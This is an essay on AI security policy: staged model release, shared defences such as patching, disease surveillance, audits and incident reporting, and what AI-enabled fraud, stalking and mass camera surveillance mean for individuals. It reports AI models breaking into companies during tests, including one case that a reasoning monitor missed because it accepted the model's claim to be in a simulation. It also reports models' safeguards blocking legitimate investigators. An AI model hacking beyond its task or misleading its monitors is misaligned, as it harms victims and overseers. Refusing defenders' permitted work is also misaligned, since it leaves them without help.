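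Her short essay does not settle whether the version on sale could have safeguards. If it could, the company would keep the unrestricted version for itself and so retain the advantage the rule is meant to remove. Without safeguards, anyone with enough money could buy help creating a plague.

Delaying a model's wide release can reduce much of the hacking threat. The company could first give the full model to people who maintain important software, government defenders and competitors, then sell it widely once they have fixed the worst flaws. The delay can't be long, because open-weight models have recently been only three to seven months behind the best models on sale.

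Hugging Face's experience shows why defenders need access to capable AI models before an attack. When its staff asked leading commercial models to analyse the break-in, safeguards blocked the requests because the models could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The security executive Alex Stamos blamed White House restrictions for making American models harder to use in defence, according to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). Hugging Face advises others to have a capable model of their own ready, though it does not object to safeguards. OpenAI has since added the company to its trusted-access programme for defenders.

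Biology needs a much longer restriction because nobody can repair human immune systems within days, as is sometimes possible with software. The company should probably limit the most dangerous biological abilities to vetted laboratories while vaccines and treatments lag behind. It should also accept the other half of Cotra's bargain and stop its own staff from using those abilities without outside supervision. If that is too burdensome, it could try to leave the dangerous knowledge out of the model, as Moonshot did for hacking, with only partial success.

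Cotra's rule would also need to define "use". OpenAI was testing its unreleased prototype when the model helped to break into Hugging Face. If testing counts as use, the rule would have required OpenAI to offer that model for sale, but if testing is exempt, a company could call almost anything a test. A better rule might give independent evaluators and the government access as soon as a company starts using a model for real work, and require a public sale only after they have examined it. This would prevent secret use without putting every new model on the market immediately, but it would also make the evaluators a target for spies.

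### Measures that help against more than one threat

Some defences avoid the conflict because they do not give anyone a more powerful model. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) argues for prioritising measures that avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than winning the race or slowing it down. Several such measures would help against the threats in at least two rows of the table.

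Repairing software is the clearest example of a measure that counters several threats. Once a developer has fixed a flaw, criminals, AI companies and AI agents that have escaped from a test can no longer use it to enter the system. The main drawback is that intelligence agencies lose a way into their targets' computers. A government worried about its own AI companies should be more willing to accept that loss, since those companies can now find the same flaws.

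Disease surveillance protects people from natural outbreaks as well as deliberate ones. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, ran ten exercises with 119 participants about the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. The participants debated whether to restrict AI models or to pursue particular dangerous groups, but they ranked better surveillance and early warning as the greatest need. Better surveillance would do nothing to stop a coup, but it would not make one easier. Early detection also saves few lives if nobody can make enough tests, masks or vaccines.

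Audits can look for both secret loyalties and weak safeguards against misuse. Anthropic has agreed to let METR examine the break-ins for at least eight weeks, with access to staff and transcripts. The arrangement is voluntary, and a company that meant to defy its government would not sign one. Shamir and colleagues' participants suggested using public funding and government contracts to obtain such information. This approach would work best on companies that still need the money.

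Auditors also have to examine both what a model did and the reasons it gave. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' written reasoning on the records of the break-ins. It would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

Incident reporting may be the cheapest measure. OpenAI published its account on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to begin its own search two days later. By the following day, Anthropic had found three break-ins that had gone unnoticed, even by the victims, for up to three months. In work on national resilience, RAND staff have also sketched an AI version of the "See Something, Say Something" campaign that followed the September 11 attacks, but members of the public would have had little chance of spotting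 these cases. A reporting law that covered only customers' use of AI products would also have missed them, because every one happened during a test.

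## What each threat means for an individual

A national security planner can call a year a success if it brought no coup, plague or lost province, even if criminals robbed millions of people, but the victims might disagree. Hobbes wrote in Part II of *Leviathan* that subjects owe a ruler obedience only while he has the power to protect them, because "the end of Obedience is Protection". When he can no longer protect them, they may defend themselves or turn to someone else for protection.

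The bargain can fail because the state does not protect a person from other people, or because the state is free to harm that person itself. Hobbes worried far more about danger from other people. He thought a sovereign could do no injustice to a subject, although he held that anyone may resist being killed. John Locke, in *Second Treatise of Civil Government* (1690), thought it foolish to accept an absolute ruler for the sake of safety. He compared it to guarding against polecats and foxes while being content to be "devoured by lions".

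### Fraud and extortion

A state can fail to stop fraud without losing military strength. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), criminal organisations in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams and force trafficked people to do the work. The American military could defeat any of these organisations, but that does not protect a pensioner in Ohio who thinks she is messaging a financial adviser. Police can arrest only people they can find, and many losses are too small to justify a long investigation.

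AI makes each attempt cheaper. Suppose a scam takes $500 from one target in a hundred, so each target is worth $5 on average. The scam loses money if the criminal has to pay somebody $10 to talk to each target, but makes money if a chatbot does it for 10 cents. It then becomes profitable to try everyone, including people who used to be too poor or too careful to be worth targeting.

In 2025, the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. These were about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of those losses. "Distress" scams, in which a caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble, accounted for only about $5 million.

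The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. But AI probably does not double what a scammer can take. Investment scams, which cause large losses with or without AI, make up about a fifth of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. Among investment scams alone, the average loss was about $145,000 when the complaint mentioned AI and $118,500 overall.

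Most victims never tell the federal authorities. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) surveyed 5,173 American adults, and 6% said they had lost money to a scam in 2025, which amounts to about 15 million people nationwide. Respondents thought 12% of the scams in their households had involved AI or a deepfake (a realistic fake video, image or recording). If that share holds for all 15 million, about 1.8 million people lost money to such scams, some 80 times the number of AI-related complaints to the FBI. The true number may be higher, since good fakes are hard to notice.

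Gallup estimates total losses at $68 billion, based on a survey partly funded by banks and technology companies. American Banker reports that another survey, without bank funding, estimated about $37 billion. Half of the victims in Gallup's survey lost $500 or less, but 21% of affected households reported severe financial hardship as a result.

It is harder to say how much fraud AI has added. Total losses reported to the FBI rose by 26% in 2025, but the bureau has no earlier figures on AI-related fraud for comparison. In Britain, fraud losses rose by only 4%, to £1.28 billion, though losses to investment scams rose by 40%, according to Eastern Eye's *AI-powered investment scams cost Britons £221m* (2026). If AI were overwhelming the banks' defences, the British total would probably have risen faster.

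Extortion needs even less persuasion. Blackmailers used to have to trick someone into sending an intimate picture, but they can now make a fake one from an ordinary photograph. The FBI counted 1,764 AI-related extortion complaints, with losses of $2.9 million. Many victims are too ashamed to come forward, so these figures are probably among the least complete in its report.

### Stalking and targeted violence

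Stalking also used to take a lot of work. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) tested whether AI agents could identify the people behind anonymous profiles. The researchers took profiles of known people, removed the identifying details, and gave each agent a description and a web search tool. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. A stalker can now afford an investigation that once required a private detective, although someone who deliberately hides their identity may be harder to find than the people in this test.

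Harassers can also use AI to recruit strangers. A Massachusetts man agreed in 2025 to plead guilty to stalking a university professor, partly by setting up chatbots that posed as her, gave out her address and invited men to her home. That year the FBI received 763 AI-related complaints about harassment or stalking and 95 about threats of violence.

Cases of planned killing are rarer. *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), an analysis by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), examines twelve violent plots in which people used chatbots. At least eleven such plots in Europe and North America date from 2025 or later. The recent dates may partly reflect how common chatbots have become, since a plotter who uses one today might have found the same information elsewhere a few years ago.

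In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people at her home and a school in Tumbler Ridge, a small Canadian town. The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026) reports that eight months earlier OpenAI had banned an account linked to her but had not notified the police. A private company therefore had a warning that the police lacked, although the ban does not prove that ChatGPT helped her carry out the attack. The family of a wounded girl is suing the company.

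AP's *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that on 3 December American prosecutors asked AI companies for stronger safeguards against people using chatbots to plan gun violence. Requiring companies to report suspicious users would produce many false alarms. Suppose a billion people use chatbots, 100 of them are planning an attack, and a monitor catches 90 of those while wrongly flagging one innocent user in a thousand. The police would receive about a million names, with one real attacker for every 11,000 innocent people. A rule that covered only specific and imminent threats would miss more attackers but expose far fewer people's private conversations.

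### Common harms and rare ones

The table converts these counts into rough yearly chances. The complaint figures are minimums because many victims never complain.

| Harm | Rough chance in a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Losing money to any scam | 1 in 17 | American adults, Gallup |
| Losing money to a scam that seemed to use AI | 1 in 140 | American adults, from Gallup's figures |
| Reporting AI-related stalking or harassment | 1 in 450,000 | Americans, FBI |
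| Reporting an AI-related threat of violence | 1 in 3.6 million | Americans, FBI |
| Dying in an attack like Tumbler Ridge | 1 in 48 million | Eight deaths among Americans and Canadians |
| Dying by homicide of any kind | 1 in 20,000 | Recent American rates |

An American is therefore hundreds of thousands of times as likely to lose money to an AI-assisted scam as to die in an attack like the one at Tumbler Ridge. But past counts are useless for estimating the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, such as an engineered plague. If the yearly chance of an attack that kills one person in a hundred were one in a thousand, each person's risk of dying in it would be 1 in 100,000 a year. That is far below the homicide risk but nearly 500 times the Tumbler Ridge risk. The one-in-a-thousand chance is invented, and nobody can replace it with a measured one. A rare catastrophe could still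 account for most of the deaths, even though fraud is more likely to harm any one person.

### The price of watching everyone

Governments have long been able to collect more information than they could examine. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff and a larger number of informers to watch 16 million people. If one guard can follow 20 screens, watching 100 million cameras day and night would take about 22 million full-time guards, roughly as many people as all levels of American government employ combined.

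Dwarkesh Patel estimated in early 2026 that AI could do this for about $30 billion a year. He assumes that the United States has 100 million cameras and that a model processes one frame from each camera every ten seconds. Each frame takes 1,000 tokens, the units by which AI companies charge for what a model reads or writes. A million tokens cost 10 cents.

The arithmetic is right. A camera that captures one frame every ten seconds produces about 3.15 million frames a year, or 3.15 billion tokens, which cost $315. For 100 million cameras, the total is $31.5 billion. A guard paid $20 an hour to watch 20 screens would cost $8,760 per camera, about 28 times as much.

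The estimate of 100 million cameras is plausible but uncertain. Security World Market, a trade publication, reports that suppliers shipped 15.4 million cameras in the United States in 2024. At that rate, reaching 100 million would take six and a half years, so the estimate holds only if most cameras last at least that long.

Other assumptions change the price much more. Analyzing one frame per second would cost $315 billion. Skipping frames where nothing moves would cut the original figure to about $3 billion, if they make up nine frames in ten. Patel also leaves out the cost of the model's output. A 50-token note on each frame, at four times the input price per token, would raise the bill by a fifth. Nor does he count the cost of obtaining and transmitting the video, and most cameras belong to households and businesses whose recordings officials cannot automatically access.

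Patel expects the price of a given level of AI ability to fall tenfold every year. The table shows the annual cost at that rate and at two slower rates.

| Yearly fall in price | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | $31.5 billion | $315 million | $3 million |
| Threefold | $31.5 billion | $3.5 billion | $390 million |
| Half | $31.5 billion | $7.9 billion | $2 billion |

Even the slowest of these would make the cost easily affordable for the federal government by 2030. A government that wants to watch particular people can already afford to. At 86 cents per camera per day, it could analyse footage from 200 cameras around a protest for about $170 a day.

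Cheap surveillance also produces mistakes. The full system would examine about 315 trillion frames a year. If one frame in a million triggered a false alarm, there would be 315 million false alarms a year, nearly one for every American. An innocent person would need a way to find out about the mistake and get it corrected.

### Data the government can buy

Patel's claim that Americans have no constitutional protection for data they share with a bank, phone company or email provider is too sweeping. The Supreme Court ruled in the 1970s that the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches does not cover bank records or the phone numbers people dial. But in 2010 a federal appeals court required a warrant for the contents of emails, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court required one for a week of location records from a phone company.

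The government can avoid much of this protection by buying data. A 1986 law generally bars phone and email companies from voluntarily giving customer records to the government, but it does not cover most data brokers, which buy location and other data from apps and resell it. *Carpenter* concerned a court order to a phone company and did not address purchases. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think it needed a warrant for location data it bought. In 2024 the House passed a bill to require court approval for such purchases, but the Senate did not vote on it. Montana restricted purchases by state and local agencies in 2025.

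Cameras raise a related problem, because their owners can usually hand over recordings without a warrant. Courts may still limit how those recordings are combined. Baltimore's police used aircraft to record the movements of nearly everyone outdoors in the city. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that tracking people this way without a warrant was unconstitutional, even though anyone could have seen them in the street. A nationwide camera system could face a similar challenge, but somebody would have to learn that it existed and bring the case.

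### Four outcomes for one person

A person's safety depends on who holds power and on what happens when that power is turned against them.

| Outcome | Protection from other people | Protection from whoever rules |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, accountable state | Good against armed groups, patchy against fraud | Courts, elections and a free press |
| Strong, unaccountable state | Often good for people the ruler does not dislike | None that the ruler cannot remove |
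| Dominant company | Probably good for paying customers | Courts while the company obeys them, then only its own complaints process |
| Contested territory | Poor, with each side punishing people who help the other | Mostly flight |

Hobbes would rank contested territory as the worst outcome, since he thought almost any ruler was better than none. Locke thought an absolute ruler could be worse, because people without a government are at least free to judge their own case and defend themselves. There is some historical evidence for both views. Civilians caught between an army and an armed group often want one side to win, whichever it is, if only to stop the fighting. But the Khmer Rouge government killed roughly a fifth of Cambodia's people in under four years through execution, hunger and overwork, and few civil wars have been as deadly.

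AI strengthens Locke's case. He observed that even a selfish ruler stops his subjects from killing one another, just as a farmer protects working animals, because they "labour and drudge" for his profit. If machines did the work and the fighting, the ruler would have less reason to keep his subjects safe and less to fear from mistreating them.

Life under a dominant company might feel ordinary. The company could protect its customers from scams and hackers better than many governments do. By Hobbes's reasoning, people would gradually give their obedience to whoever protected them, even if the company had never asked to rule. They would discover how weak their position was only when they had a dispute with the company. Someone whose bank closes their account can sue or go to another bank, but someone cut off by the only important AI company might have nowhere else to go.

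A strong, accountable state is the best of the four for most people, but it has to be accountable to everyone, including the people it is most likely to neglect. Residents of a neighbourhood where the police never come already live in something closer to contested territory, whatever rights they have under the national constitution.

### What one person can do

Some precautions work well against voice-cloning scams. Huffman (2026), in *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*, recommends calling the relative or bank yourself on their real number, which the scammer usually won't answer, though the cloned voice may be perfect. Families can also agree on a password for emergencies. Victims who report a transfer within hours give the FBI a better chance of freezing the money.

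Vigilance offers only limited protection, however. The victims in Gallup's research included an accountant who knew the correct procedure for checking payments and a student of cybersecurity. A person has to be careful every time, and 41% of American adults say they receive at least one scam attempt a day. Someone who receives one attempt a day and spots 99.9% of them still has about a 31% chance of falling for at least one within a year.

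Banks and phone companies can stop many attempts at once, but they have more reason to do so if they must pay when they fail. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund up to £85,000 to most people tricked into sending money by domestic bank transfer. American law generally protects customers against transfers they did not authorise, which leaves out many victims who sent the money themselves. In Gallup's survey, victims personally sent the money in about half of the scams, and two-thirds recovered nothing.

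Individuals have even fewer options against surveillance. They can encrypt messages and refuse apps access to their location, but they cannot avoid every neighbour's doorbell camera. Legislatures or courts have to set limits on buying data or combining camera feeds, and whoever enforces those limits must be someone the agency under investigation cannot dismiss.

### Would private AI protect people as private arms are said to?

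Some people hope that citizens could use their own AI to resist a powerful government. Reason magazine's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* quotes WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange, who in 2012 described cryptographic tools controlled by their users as "a sort of use of force". The article argues for a similar technological defence against the abuse of AI, including models trained to respect liberty.

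The traditional argument for private arms relies on armed citizens outnumbering the government's soldiers. In *Federalist* No. 46 (1788), James Madison reckoned that a federal army of at most 25,000 to 30,000 men would face nearly half a million armed citizens. Each citizen with a musket added roughly one soldier's worth of force. The strength of AI depends instead on computing power. A government with a thousand times as many chips as a group of citizens can run a thousand times as many copies of the same model, however many citizens there are. Patel similarly concludes that AI multiplies whatever power people already have, and that the government starts with the monopoly on violence.

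Encryption is a better example for Assange's side. Each extra binary digit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so 20 more digits cancel out a millionfold advantage in computing power. But this works only while the attacker has to guess. An attacker could avoid guessing by exploiting a mathematical weakness of the kind Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December, or by hacking a phone. Encrypting messages also doesn't stop cameras from recording people's faces.

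Training models to refuse surveillance work would help only until open-weight models can describe camera footage well enough to do that work, which Patel expects by 2028 at the latest.

Private AI is more useful for ordinary disputes with the state. It can help a person understand a search warrant, find the error in a benefits decision or draft an appeal against a false match from a camera. Journalists can use it to search thousands of pages of public records for signs of illegal spying. These uses depend on judges who will hear the case and officials who will obey the ruling, so private AI helps most where the government is already accountable.
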